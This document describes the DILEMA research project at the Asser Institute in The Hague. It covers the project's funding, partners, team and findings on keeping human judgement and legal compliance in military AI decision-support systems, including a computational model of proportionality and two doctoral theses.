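# The DILEMA project at the Asser Institute: origins, funding, team and timeline

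## How the project began and won its Dutch research grant

DILEMA (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence) was a research project at the T.M.C. Asser Instituut, a centre for international and European law in The Hague. The international lawyer Berenice Boutin led a team of lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists who studied how armed forces can use artificial intelligence to support human judgement rather than replace it. In November 2019 the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the main public funder of research in the Netherlands, awarded the project €615,000. Work began in September 2020 and was planned to last four years.

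The Asser Institute is named after Tobias Asser, the Dutch jurist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1911. Nine Dutch universities founded it, and it opened in 1965. The institute's *Annual report 2021* describes it as an independent foundation with close ties to the University of Amsterdam. The grant reflected those ties, since both of Boutin's co-applicants were Amsterdam professors and the institute said when it announced the award that Boutin would carry out the project on behalf of the university.

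### The law and the technology

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and lawyers discussing AI in war often refer to three of its rules. Distinction requires the parties to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

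None of this is easy to calculate. "Excessive", for example, has no numerical definition. A commander has to weigh two unlike things, often quickly and with poor information, which is why people worry about machines doing part of the weighing.

Most of the public debate has been about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. Boutin pointed out in a 2022 article, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, that this is a fairly narrow category. Armed forces can also use AI to analyse drone footage, estimate the damage an attack would do or predict an adversary's next move. Much of this is decision support, in which software analyses data and produces recommendations, and a human formally makes the decision.

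That is safer in one respect, since a person can still refuse. But suppose a program sifts thousands of images overnight and marks forty vehicles as probable rocket launchers. The officer who has to approve the list can't repeat the analysis and may not be able to find out why the program picked those forty, and so has the authority to decide but little real control over the decision. Boutin described the result as automation bias, the tendency of operators to follow recommendations they can't really evaluate.

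Researchers discuss this loss in terms of human agency. A 2025 policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, defines agency as the ability to make choices and act, and says that people and machines come to share it in varying proportions. DILEMA took up the same concern some years earlier. The University of Amsterdam noted in its account of the new grant that many people regard fully autonomous weapons as a red line, but that nobody had settled where to draw it. It added that AI would affect far more of military planning than weapons.

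### Boutin's earlier work

Boutin came to the subject from the law of responsibility, the rules that determine when a state must answer for a breach of international law. According to the Asser Institute's profile *Dr Berenice Boutin*, she completed a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam in 2015 on how to allocate responsibility in collaborative military operations. In 2018 and 2019 she had a project funded by the Gerda Henkel Foundation, a German funder of humanities research. She studied what the growing autonomy of military technology means, in concept and in policy, for the responsibility of states.

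If a soldier from one country breaks the law while serving under another country's command, lawyers have to work out whose conduct it was. A targeting algorithm raises much of the same problem, because different people design, buy and switch on the system, and the harm may not match what any of them intended.

Boutin credited both the Gerda Henkel and the NWO funding for a 2022 article that addresses that puzzle in three parts. The first covers when battlefield conduct involving AI can be attributed to a state, the second covers what states owe while developing or buying a system, before they deploy it, and the third covers responsibility connected to the acts of other states or private companies. The second part is the most closely linked to DILEMA. In it, Boutin argued for compliance by design, under which a state should incur responsibility if it fails to ensure that its AI systems embed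 its international obligations from the start, so a ministry could be in breach before any fighting began.

Since the article appeared after DILEMA had started, it can't show on its own that the Gerda Henkel project produced the idea. But Boutin's interest in design and in bringing lawyers and computer scientists together predated the grant. In 2018 she wrote a position paper on AI and international law with Haye Hazenberg and Jeroen van den Hoven for a programme on responsible innovation at Delft University of Technology. The NWO programme that later funded DILEMA was also called "Responsible innovation". In 2019 Boutin organised a winter academy on AI and international law at the Asser Institute, with introductory sessions on the technology for lawyers and on the law for computer scientists.

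The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs also commissioned a report from an Asser expert meeting on gaps in the regulation of warfare and dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Boutin wrote it with Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock, who joined the Asser Institute only in 2020, and the institute's *Annual report 2020* lists it among that year's research highlights. The written report therefore came after DILEMA's award and is better read as a companion to the project than as one of its sources.

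### The call for proposals

NWO's Platform for Responsible Innovation is abbreviated NWO-MVI, from the Dutch *maatschappelijk verantwoord innoveren*. DANS's *NWO publishes 3 calls on digitalisation of the Social Sciences and Humanities* describes research under this heading as mapping the ethical and societal aspects of new technology and looking for solutions. A proposal that only criticised military AI from the outside would therefore have been hard to fit into the programme.

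The call that DILEMA answered, "Responsible Innovation. Designing for public values in a digital world", was one of three on digitalisation that NWO's social sciences and humanities division brought out in the spring of 2019. NWO ran it together with the municipality of The Hague and four ministries: Interior and Kingdom Relations, Foreign Affairs, Defence, and Justice and Security. Applicants had to choose one of four themes:

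- what new digital technology means for the rule of law
- how to protect privacy and other human rights in digital networks
- how research with big data can serve democratic public life
- the complexity that hyper-connectivity creates for public and private actors

DILEMA, a project about military AI and legal compliance, seems to fit best under the rule of law theme, although the award notices do not list it under any of the four themes.

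*Designing for public values in a digital world*, a notice from CLICKNL, the Dutch innovation network for the creative industries, sets out the conditions for funding. Each consortium needed researchers from the humanities, the natural sciences and the social sciences. The main applicant had to have a doctorate and a post at a Dutch university or an NWO-recognised institute, and there had to be at least one co-applicant. At least one private party had to contribute but could not be an applicant. Private contributions had to equal at least 10 per cent of the sum requested from NWO and could consist entirely of work or facilities. Preliminary proposals were due on 19 March 2019 and full proposals on 18 June.

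DILEMA's mixture of disciplines may well have reflected what Boutin thought the subject needed, but it was also a condition of entry, as was having a private partner. NWO (2016) had already required a private partner to pay part of the costs in an earlier round of the same programme, so the rule was not invented for a military project. If Boutin's team asked for exactly the €615,000 it received, the minimum private share would have been €61,500. The award notices give no figure for the partners' actual contributions.

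Through the call, NWO sought new knowledge that would "strengthen the policy of the partners", one of whom was the Ministry of Defence. Research could strengthen the ministry's policy by showing that it was wrong, but this was still public funding for research meant to be useful to the partners.

### The award and the two titles

NWO chose five projects and divided €3.1 million among them, the University of Amsterdam (2019) reported on 26 November 2019. The projects all concerned digital technology and public values, and DILEMA was the one with a military focus. It received almost exactly a fifth of the money. Researchers at that university won two of the other grants, one to study how engineers write values into technical standards and one, worth €750,000, to study political microtargeting in Dutch elections.

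Boutin was the main applicant for the grant, which has the project number MVI.19.017. The co-applicants were Terry Gill, a professor of military law, and Tom van Engers, who works on computational approaches to law. The university's announcement of the award and the Asser Institute's *NWO Grant awarded to the DILEMA Project* (2019) both date from the last week of November, so the December date in the institute's *Annual report 2019* must be loose wording.

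NWO awarded the grant under a different and more informative title than DILEMA, "Agency and Compliance by Design in Military AI Technologies". "Agency" is the human capacity to judge and decide, which the project was meant to protect. "Compliance by design" means building the legal requirements into a system and its testing, so that compliance doesn't rest on the user alone.

The exact date of the name change is unclear. The institute's post of 27 November 2019 has DILEMA in its heading, but the post is on the project's own website, so the heading may have been written later. The University of Amsterdam (2019) still used the original title on 3 December. The institute's annual report for 2019 uses the old name when describing the award and the new one in its plans for 2020. By the formal start in September 2020, only DILEMA was in use.

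The plan appears to have stayed the same when the name changed. Both when the grant was awarded and when the project started, the institute said the aim was to ensure that military AI would "support but never replace" critical judgement by human soldiers. Both times, it divided the work into the same three questions of why, where and how to keep people involved. Every description of the project still mentioned agency, although the new title did not.

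### Partners and independence

The Asser Institute named five partners in November 2019. When it announced the start of the project ten months later, all five remained and three more had joined.

| Partner | What it is | On the list from |
|---|---|---|
| TNO | Dutch organisation for applied research, including defence research | Award, 2019 |
| Thales Nederland | Dutch branch of the defence and electronics company Thales | Award, 2019 |
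| The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) | Think tank on security and defence | Award, 2019 |
| PAX | Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons | Award, 2019 |
| Graduate Institute, Geneva | Academic institute for international affairs | Award, 2019 |
| Ministry of Defence | Dutch ministry responsible for the armed forces | Start, 2020 |
| NATO Office of Legal Affairs | The alliance's own lawyers | Start, 2020 |
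| International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (ISMLLW) | Association of military and academic lawyers | Start, 2020 |

The original five ranged from a company that makes military systems to an organisation that wants some of those systems banned. The three newcomers all come from the military and legal side, and they brought the project closer to the people who would have to apply its advice. A legal adviser at NATO or in the ministry can tell a researcher which safeguards an operations room would use, and an engineer at Thales can tell when a legal requirement is too vague to build. Academic lawyers working alone tend to find these things out late, if at all. The additions also reduced the share of campaigning organisations, since PAX was the only one among the five at the award and still the only one among the eight at the start.

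DILEMA's partnerships raise a question about its independence, because the project set out to determine what limits the law places on military AI, and its partners included a likely buyer and a likely seller of such systems. The Ministry of Defence helped run the funding programme and then became a partner in the project. There was also an overlap in personnel, as the start notice lists van Engers, one of the two project supervisors, with affiliations to both the University of Amsterdam and TNO.

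The crude version of the worry, that Thales paid for the conclusions it wanted, doesn't fit the facts very well. Most of the money was public, a private party could not be an applicant, and the required contribution was small and might never have been cash. While the grant was running, Boutin also argued in print that a state can incur responsibility at the development stage, a conclusion that a defence ministry is unlikely to have asked for.

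Partners can influence research without changing its findings, by making some questions more natural to ask than others. This concern is harder to dismiss than direct interference. DILEMA studied how armed forces could use AI lawfully and keep people in charge. Someone who wants AI kept out of targeting altogether would object that this question already assumes some use is acceptable. The University of Amsterdam's account of the plan mentions leveraging the potential benefits of AI for the military within the rule of law, but it also treats the case against fully autonomous weapons as serious. The project therefore assumed that some uses were acceptable, though not all. Its funding programme, which was built around design, also assumed that some were.

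The published safeguards for independence are general. The Asser Institute describes its research as independent and, on its *Research strands* page, endorses the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Academic Research, which includes independence among its principles. Neither the award notice nor the start notice contains a rule specific to DILEMA, such as whether partners could comment on drafts or delay publication. The consortium's agreements may well include such terms, as these agreements often do, but a published statement would have been more useful to outsiders than the general code.

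### Its place in the institute

The Asser Institute groups its researchers into strands, each with a theme and a coordinator. DILEMA began in "Human dignity and human security in international and European law", one of three strands in the institute's *Asser Strategic Research Agenda 2016-2020*. Christophe Paulussen, a specialist in counter-terrorism, coordinated the strand. Its members took a human rights approach to subjects as varied as foreign fighters, international criminal trials and laws about historical memory. Military AI was one of their many interests.

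The annual reports show fairly exactly when DILEMA changed research strands. The institute still used the three old strands in its report on 2021. The *Asser Strategic Research Agenda 2022-2026* replaced them with four, including "Regulation in the public interest: Disruptive technologies in peace and security", and listed Boutin as that strand's coordinator and its members as of 1 January 2022. The institute's *Annual report 2022* is the first to place DILEMA under that heading. An older project page, *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, places it in the human dignity strand, so the page and the 2022 report describe the same project at different stages.

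The new strand covered AI, biochemical weapons, small arms and commercial drones, but most of its seven founding members worked on DILEMA, and the agenda put the project first among the strand's activities. In 2019 Boutin had been a researcher with a new grant in a colleague's strand. A little over two years later, the subject of that grant had its own strand, with an agenda that ran to 2026, two years past the end of the four years NWO had agreed to fund.

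## What the project asked and how it joined law, ethics and computer science

DILEMA's main question was how to make sure that AI in the armed forces would "support but never replace" soldiers' critical judgement. The Asser Institute divided it into three parts: why human involvement in certain military functions is essential, where it matters most for obeying the law and holding people to account, and how engineers can secure it in the technology.

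The wording left the team to work out which judgements are critical, because "never" is absolute but applies only to critical judgement. Few people would mind, for example, if a computer took over a soldier's estimates of fuel consumption. Asking why human involvement is essential also presupposes that it is. Although the main question mentions only soldiers, the plan covered the development of military AI as well as its use, so it also concerned engineers and buyers.

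### Advice that takes the place of a decision

The project looked beyond autonomous weapons, which diplomats had largely focused on. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) points out that those talks have left out decision-support systems. Software that only advises seemed less worrying because a human checks its output and can presumably correct its mistakes.

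The institute doubted that this check always works. It accepted that such software remains "formally under direct human supervision", but asked whether some of it might in practice substitute for the human decision. Automation bias is one way this can happen. Less obviously, software can settle part of a decision even when nobody follows its advice blindly. A commander may choose carefully among three options without learning that the software discarded a fourth. Or a system may rank a hundred possible targets, and the staff may start at the top and run out of time halfway down.

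This explains why the project was built around human agency as well as human control. Control is a person's power over a machine, such as the power to stop or overrule it, whereas agency is the person's own capacity to judge and decide. An officer who has a working veto but cannot tell when to use it has control but not much agency. When the project started, the Asser Institute said the team would look in particular at "subtle ways" in which AI can reduce agency. The idea was still not standard in June 2026, when Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, told UN talks in Geneva that human agency was an under-recognised dimension of human judgement and control.

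Later events gave the institute's doubt some support. Dorsey argues that recent conflicts show a real risk of armed forces using decision-support systems to select and even nominate targets, although many of the examples come from press reports. The wider scope also made the project harder, because software that influences decisions is more difficult to define than a weapon campaigners want to ban. Almost any software in a headquarters has some influence on decisions, so the team needed a way to tell ordinary influence from the kind that displaces judgement.

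### The three research posts

The institute planned to recruit one researcher for each part of the question.

A postdoctoral researcher in philosophy would work on the "why" question. They would study the functions of human agency, meaning what people gain when a person rather than a machine decides, and analyse how current or future AI might affect them. The results could then help the lawyer decide where people are needed. For example, one well-informed person in the chain of command might be enough if human judgement matters because someone has to answer for an attack, but people have to be close to the facts if it matters because they notice things that the data leave out. The plan does not describe in any detail how the philosopher's results would reach the lawyer, but the "where" question is hard to answer without them.

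A PhD researcher in law would address the "where" question by studying compliance with international law and accountability for violations. The plan called for a "granular" approach that separated types of AI and categories of military activity. This makes sense because a program that plans routes for supply trucks raises different legal problems from one that recommends targets.

The lawyer would also study how ministries buy systems, a stage the institute considered relatively unexplored. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but their obligations for software that only gives advice are less clear. A legal objection is also much cheaper to act on before the ministry signs the contract. The institute expected to identify from this work which forms and degrees of control people should exercise,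 at which stages and over which functions.

A postdoctoral researcher in computer science would address the "how", using the ethical and legal boundaries that the other two had identified. This researcher would develop methods for building legal norms into military technology, and standards for verifying and certifying that a system complies. The researcher would identify what a tester should examine before certifying a system, but the plan excluded writing system specifications, the detailed requirements from which engineers build a product. That limit was realistic for one person on a two-year contract, but someone else would have to show that a working system could meet the standards.

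By March 2021, the job had grown to include "prototypical tools" and mechanisms to monitor and enforce compliance, according to the Asser Institute's *Vacancy for a Post-Doctoral Researcher in Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It still included one task from the original plan, testing how far optimising a system for legal norms also makes it safe and effective. The answer would matter to a defence ministry, which would have to decide how much performance to give up for compliance if the two goals didn't coincide.

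The contracts did not allow the three researchers to work strictly one after another. The Asser Institute's *PhD candidate in public international law*, the advertisement for the law post, offered one year with a possible extension to four. The computer scientist was to start in September 2021 for two years. That contract would end about a year before a four-year doctorate begun in September 2020, so the computer scientist would have to rely on drafts and conversation. The plan did allow the researchers to respond to each other's work. ACIL's *Responsible use of AI technologies in the military context* (2019), a notice from the Amsterdam Center for International Law, mentions policy simulations that would give the team a "constant feedback loop" for refining its proposals. For instance, if an engineer found that nobody could test a legal requirement, the lawyer could restate it.

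### Whether the law depends on human agency

The philosopher also had to test an assumption behind the other two posts. The Asser Institute's *Vacancy published for a Post-Doctoral Researcher* (2020) states that human agency helps to realise public values and is "a precondition to compliance with international norms and accountability". The case for this assumption isn't equally good for compliance and accountability.

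On compliance, the best argument in favour is that some rules of war require an act of judgement as well as an acceptable result. A commander has to consider whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and software that outputs "proportionate" has not done this. To show how far a program's reasons can be from human ones, Boutin gives the example of an algorithm trained to tell wolves from huskies, which had treated snow in the background as a defining feature of the animal. Such a program can be right in many cases, but if the law requires a reasonable judgement, a correct result reached for a reason no person would accept does not satisfy it.

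However, much of humanitarian law exists to protect civilians, and whether they are protected depends on the outcome, not on who or what decided it. A missile that diverts when a bus comes into view spares the passengers even though no person made a judgement at that moment, and full human agency does not prevent a soldier from committing a massacre.

There is also a dispute about when the judgement must take place. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, cite a common view that delegating a task to a machine moves the human decision "forward" to an earlier point rather than eliminating it. On this view the commander remains responsible, and must know how reliable the system is and roughly how it will behave. Van Engers was one of DILEMA's two supervisors, so the project was open to people who did not think a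 human must judge at the moment of attack.

It seems unfair to blame an officer who couldn't have known that a recommendation was wrong, which supports the assumption about accountability, at least for individuals. But states can be responsible too, and Boutin argues that the two kinds of responsibility operate side by side. A state that breaks the law has to stop, make reparation and, where appropriate, offer guarantees that it won't happen again, even if no single officer was really in control. Such a guarantee means little unless people inside the state can find out what went wrong and change it, so agency is also needed at the level of the organisation.

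In its weak form, the assumption is that some people must exercise judgement at some stage. This is almost impossible to refute, because every system has designers and buyers. The stronger version, that the officer approving an attack must exercise real judgement, would matter more in practice and is easier to dispute. It is more convincing for proportionality than for a narrow task such as telling military from civilian aircraft. Zurek and colleagues expected machines to manage that task in the near future.

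The institute asked the philosopher to find "fundamental rationales for safeguarding human agency" and also to test whether agency was as important as the team assumed. Combining these tasks in one post made a negative answer awkward, and such an answer would also have undercut two colleagues whose work depended on the assumption.

### Putting a number on "excessive"

Engineers often give software a goal function, a formula that scores possible outcomes so that the program can search for the best one. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, show what a formula for proportionality might look like. They write IH for the incidental harm expected from an attack, MA for the military advantage and p for the point at which harm becomes excessive. An attack is then lawful under this rule if

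IH / MA ≤ p

In an invented example, the harm is 4, the advantage is 10 and p is 0.5. The ratio is 0.4, which is below p, so the attack passes. If a second analyst rates the same advantage at 7, the ratio rises to about 0.57 and the attack fails, although the situation has not changed.

All three inputs are hard to quantify. Commanders agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but Zurek and colleagues point out that it is much less clear how to compare the death of a farmer with that of a health worker, or a destroyed museum with a destroyed hotel full of guests. Military advantage has no natural unit, and the treaty gives no value for p. A computer model needs numbers for all three. Human commanders can manage without them, because the legal test is whether a reasonable commander could have reached the same judgement, and two reasonable commanders may disagree.

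To deal with this, the team planned first to have experts from law, ethics, the armed forces, engineering and psychology try to agree on which public values should guide military AI. The team would then treat the rules of humanitarian law as practical expressions of those values, and develop methods to "assign, optimise, and quantify" both the values and the rules as goal functions.

The last step is doubtful. Experts could easily agree that civilian life has great value and still not know whether p should be 0.5 or 0.05. Even if they chose a figure, they would have no authority to write it into the law, and a commander who relied on it would still have to defend the attack as reasonable. The best reply is that commanders already apply some threshold, and others can at least inspect and criticise one that is written down. Kwik and colleagues favour a hybrid system partly for this reason.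 It would use machine learning to handle a complex battlefield but stay transparent enough for people to predict its behaviour and hold someone accountable.

Dorsey worries about the opposite danger, that numbers will replace judgement. Armed forces were already using figures such as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths used in assessing strikes, and AI can apply such figures faster and to far more targets. Numbers can hardly be kept out of targeting altogether, so what matters is whether a commander treats them as one piece of information or as the answer.

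In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), a simulated human operator and AI agent assess proportionality together. Their score was positive for only 44 per cent of the mission window, which failed the model's legal test and meant that they had to delay, abort or replan the attack. The result is cautious, and such a number is easily taken as the answer, but it reflects the law only if the model weighs harm and advantage as the law would, which is disputed. Maathuis (2026) observed in a paper for a European conference on cyber warfare that computational models for military decision support rarely address automated proportionality assessment.

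Compliance by design does not have to depend on solving this problem, because Boutin presents it primarily as a legal duty on states. *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024) also treats it as a legal approach, and puts more emphasis on the stages before deployment. A state might meet such a duty by restricting where its forces use a system, or by making the system display its uncertainty, without writing a formula for "excessive". The plan's work on testing and certification suits this approach better than its aim of turning values into goal functions.

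### An illustration: one recommended strike

In an invented case, a decision-support system recommends a night strike on a two-storey building, which it classifies as an enemy command post because of radio signals and vehicle movements. It estimates that the strike would kill three civilians. An officer has fifteen minutes to approve or refuse. The estimate relies on a pre-war census, but the previous afternoon a liaison officer heard that several displaced families had moved into the basement.

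One reason to involve the officer is that they might connect the report about the basement with the estimate. This reason depends on the state of the technology, because a better system might read the liaison reports itself. Another reason is that someone should be able to explain afterwards why the attack was worth the risk to the families, and better software would not remove that need. The philosopher's task was to distinguish these kinds of reasons and determine which ones are sound.

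Human judgement is needed before the final approval as well, because fifteen minutes leaves little time to deal with an out-of-date census. A lawyer would therefore examine the whole process. Checking that the building is a command post involves distinction and precautions, choosing the hour and the weapon involves precautions, and deciding whether three deaths, or fifteen, would be excessive involves proportionality. Different people may have the information needed for each decision. Years earlier, a buyer at the ministry could have asked where the population data came from and what the system does when people flee their homes. If nobody asked, on Boutin's argument the state may have failed in its duty well before the strike.

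The computer scientist could tell a certifier what to check, but would not redesign the system. The screen should show the estimate as a range, with the date of the census beside it. The officer should be able to see which signals led to the classification, enter the report about the families and get a new estimate. A tester could also plant known errors in a series of recommendations and count how many of the errors officers catch within fifteen minutes. If they catch very few, human approval is mostly a formality, even if the display is clear.

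If the system also printed "proportionate" in green beside the casualty estimate, the certifier could ask the manufacturer to remove the label, because the officer has to make that judgement anyway and may make it less carefully with the label there.

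## Who did the research and what they found

The Asser Institute filled its three planned research posts, and then the team grew. Taylor Woodcock, a former intern at the institute, began the law PhD in September 2020, according to the Asser Institute's *Taylor Kate Woodcock LL.M*. Sadjad Soltanzadeh took the philosophy post and Tomasz Zurek took the computer science post. The Asser Institute's *Project Team* page lists no joining dates for them, but Zurek had joined by January 2022, when a first working paper on computing proportionality came out.

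| Person | Role | Place in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Berenice Boutin | International lawyer, project leader | Main applicant |
| Tom van Engers | Professor of legal knowledge management, also at TNO | Co-applicant |
| Terry Gill | Professor of military law | Co-applicant, absent from the later team list |
| Marten Zwanenburg | Professor of military law, also at the Netherlands Defence Academy | Joined later |
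| Taylor Woodcock | PhD researcher in law | Planned post |
| Sadjad Soltanzadeh | Researcher in ethics and philosophy of technology | Planned post |
| Tomasz Zurek | Researcher in computer science | Planned post |
| Klaudia Klonowska | PhD researcher in law | Addition |
| Magdalena Pacholska | Postdoctoral researcher in law | Addition, with an EU grant |
| Marta Bo | Senior researcher in law, also at the peace research institute SIPRI | Associate |
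| Jonathan Kwik | Researcher in law on another military AI project, ELSA Lab Defence | Associate |

Klonowska started as a junior researcher and became DILEMA's second PhD candidate. She had previously worked at HCSS, a project partner, and at Amnesty International, as she recounts in *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026). The original plan had only one PhD post, so it is unclear whether the grant, the institute or the university paid for her doctorate. The Asser Institute's *Klaudia Klonowska LL.M* places her thesis within the NWO-funded project but does not give the source of her salary.

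Pacholska's funding is much clearer. *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, an entry in the EU's CORDIS database of research projects, lists her Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant as €263,358.72, over two-fifths of what NWO gave DILEMA. The grant ran from September 2021 to August 2024. She had been a legal adviser to the Polish armed forces, and the project was meant to combine that experience with the DILEMA team's knowledge of ethics and computer science, according to CORDIS's *International responsibility for AI in the military*. The Dutch grant therefore probably helped to attract the European one.

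Zwanenburg seems to have succeeded Gill as the project's professor of military law. Zwanenburg and Thilo Marauhn supervised Klonowska's thesis, with Boutin as co-supervisor, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*. The appointment also gave the project another link to the Ministry of Defence, which runs the academy.

### A computer model of the law of targeting

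Zurek, Kwik and van Engers set out to show how a program could make the legal checks that a commander makes before an attack. They started from NATO's targeting procedure, in which staff work from the aims of an operation to a target, a weapon and finally an attack, and then review the results. In their model a "decision" is a combination of these choices, such as a particular bomb dropped on a particular bridge. Zurek and colleagues would have the program proceed as follows:

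1. It generates a list of possible decisions from intelligence about the situation.
2. It removes those aimed at people or objects that the law protects, such as wounded soldiers or a school.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and the probability of each result.
4. It scores every result for military advantage and for the welfare of civilians.
5. It weights the scores by probability to get an expected score for each decision.
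6. It puts the decisions through five tests and ranks any that pass them all by military advantage. If none passes, it does not attack.

One of the five tests is the proportionality rule. Another comes from Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol, which requires an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians least. A third is for the best available balance of advantage and harm, because a proportionate attack can still cause harm that a different weapon would have avoided. The other two exclude decisions that fall short of the commander's goals or use forbidden weapons.

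The fifth step is a weighted average. For harm, it is

expected harm = Σ (probability of a result × harm in that result)

Suppose a night strike has an 80 per cent chance of causing 1 unit of harm and a 20 per cent chance of causing 6. The expected harm is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. If the military advantage is 10 and the limit p is 0.3, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.2 and the strike passes. A daytime strike with even chances of 2 and 8 units has an expected harm of 5 and fails. In this invented example, the night strike passes despite a one in five chance of a result that would fail the test by itself (6 / 10 = 0.6). A lawyer may well accept this, since the rule concerns expected harm, but using the average is a legal decision, and a programmer could make it without noticing.

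In this hybrid design, machine learning would recognise objects and predict results where needed, while the legal tests would be explicit rules that people can read afterwards.

The model rests on large assumptions. Zurek and colleagues assume that a program can generate sensible options and distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, although they admit that recognising when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities is very difficult. They also assume that numbers can represent both advantage and civilian welfare, and that the legal rules already reflect the relevant ethical concerns. In the earlier version of the model, Kwik and colleagues called their design deliberately optimistic and did not claim that all of it could be built. They wanted to show that the task was possible "purely from a programming perspective".

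Even writing down the rules is tricky. In the 2023 version, the civilian score rises as harm falls, but the formula allows an attack only if its military advantage is no greater than p times that score. This would make a more valuable target harder to attack lawfully, which is the opposite of what the rule requires. The earlier version correctly divides harm by advantage. The 2023 formula looks like a slip and matters little in a journal article, but in a working weapon it would reverse a protection for civilians. Kwik and colleagues said that the rules would need both formal and legal verification, separately from statistical tests of the sensors and predictions.

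### Whether a program can make a legal judgement

Many lawyers doubt that this can work even with perfect code. They argue that only a human can apply the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions, because these depend on context and subjective evaluations.

Zurek and colleagues reply that the balancing is fairly easy to program. The hard part is the fourth step, scoring each result, which they call the most controversial element of their approach. A commander could do the scoring and leave the program to apply the tests. Or people could influence the scores indirectly, by writing a formula or by rating many example outcomes to train a machine-learning system to rate as they do. The three also point out that human commanders can't explain exactly how much weight they gave to each additional injured waiter or dead adjutant, and the law does not require them to.

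The reply is convincing if a commander does the scoring, but then the program has not made the disputed judgement. The version with trained ratings is weaker, because someone who rates imaginary strikes in an office has not considered the attack that the system will carry out two years later, and averaging the ratings of people who disagree doesn't show which of them was reasonable. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether this indirect influence amounts to human control, and they leave the military to choose which tasks to delegate.

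### Agency and the work of applying the law

The philosophical part of the project was about what agency is. In *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*, Soltanzadeh (2024) defined agency as impact rather than as a capacity, such as the ability to think or to will, arguing that the capacity definition explains too little of what happens when people and machines work together. Under Soltanzadeh's definition, an officer, a program and a headquarters can all have agency, in different degrees depending on how strongly they affect what happens around them. This makes it easier to say what an officer loses by signing a list that a program has written, even if the officer keeps a veto. It also means that agency no longer separates people from machines, so lawyers need a further criterion for deciding who is to blame.

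Woodcock studied agency through the everyday work of applying the law. In her thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), which she defended on 25 March, she described a targeting assessment as a practice of legal reasoning in which people establish facts, interpret open standards and justify a conclusion. She asked what happens to that assessment when the people making it rely on machine learning, whereas lawyers usually ask whether a new military technology complies with the law.

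Woodcock analysed how commanders and legal advisers reason, and then how software widens or narrows the choices they see. According to the table of contents, she applied this method to systems that produce targets, detect civilians and analyse civilian behaviour. The university has embargoed the full text until March 2028, but the abstract, the table of contents and her interview with the University of Amsterdam give a good idea of the three changes she identified.

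One is a change in how people understand the facts. A commander has to assess a particular attack in its circumstances, while a machine-learning system compares the situation with patterns in its training data. In the interview's example, a system is more likely to identify a middle-aged man walking down a road as a target than a woman doing the same. Age and sex may help find fighters statistically, but they don't establish that a particular man is one. Woodcock points out that what is statistically meaningful can differ from what is legally relevant. Such a system may also respond badly to something new, such as a local truce agreed that morning, because nothing in its data resembles it.

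The second change is that numbers enter standards that are not numerical. Woodcock is concerned about the difficulty of choosing a value for p, but she also fears that the law could come to tolerate systematic harm. Mistaking a civilian for a fighter does not necessarily break the law if the mistake was reasonable on the information available. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and makes 1,000 recommendations, about 50 will be wrong, but the commander can't tell which ones, so each error may look reasonable on its own. The 95 per cent figure may also be misleading, because accuracy rates are measured in a test environment. She wants commanders to keep "space to hesitate", which a fast system tends to remove.

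Her third change concerns legal categories. To train a classifier, engineers label examples as "civilian" or "combatant", for instance, and the system learns which features usually go with each label. If staff treat its output as a legal classification, those typical features can start to define the category. A person who behaves unusually for a civilian is then less likely to be treated as one, although the law contains no such test. Under Article 50 of the First Additional Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A classifier produces a score, so somebody has to decide how low the score must be before there is doubt.

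This is mainly an argument about what can happen to legal reasoning, and it doesn't measure how often that happens. The mechanism is plausible, particularly for reasonable mistakes, because military practice helps determine what lawyers consider reasonable. Militaries could also resist this, for example by requiring a second source before anyone acts on a classification.

### Tinkering with systems in use

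Klonowska had defended her thesis a week earlier, on 18 March 2026. Her work was more empirical than Woodcock's. She interviewed military practitioners and spent three months at the United States Military Academy at West Point. She had first studied autonomous weapons but turned to decision support after joining DILEMA, as she explained in the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Klaudia Klonowska* (2025).

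Klonowska's main argument in *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026) is that engineers and commanders work together to keep modifying, retraining and adjusting military AI systems, rather than armed forces simply buying a finished product and switching it on. She calls this "techno-legal tinkering" because the technical changes also shape legal norms. The promise of a better next version makes the current one's faults easier to tolerate, and users gradually come to see the system's uncertainty as normal.

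Her thesis traces this through three efforts by developers to make AI more useful. They try to show the whole battlefield on one screen, a "single pane of glass", which can make people forget what the sensors missed. They also try to encode the legal notion of reasonableness, and they add confidence scores so that users will trust the output more. A score of 90 per cent for "tank" is the system's own statistical estimate and may be a poor guide to how often the system is right. A lawyer may take "confidence" to mean near-certainty that the target is lawful.

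Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that tinkering with systems is necessary, but that militaries usually can't test updated systems adequately and that a small change to the code can have large consequences. A legal review that approved a system in January may therefore be of little use in judging the version officers are using in June. Refusing updates is also a problem, because an old model gets worse as the enemy changes its equipment and tactics.

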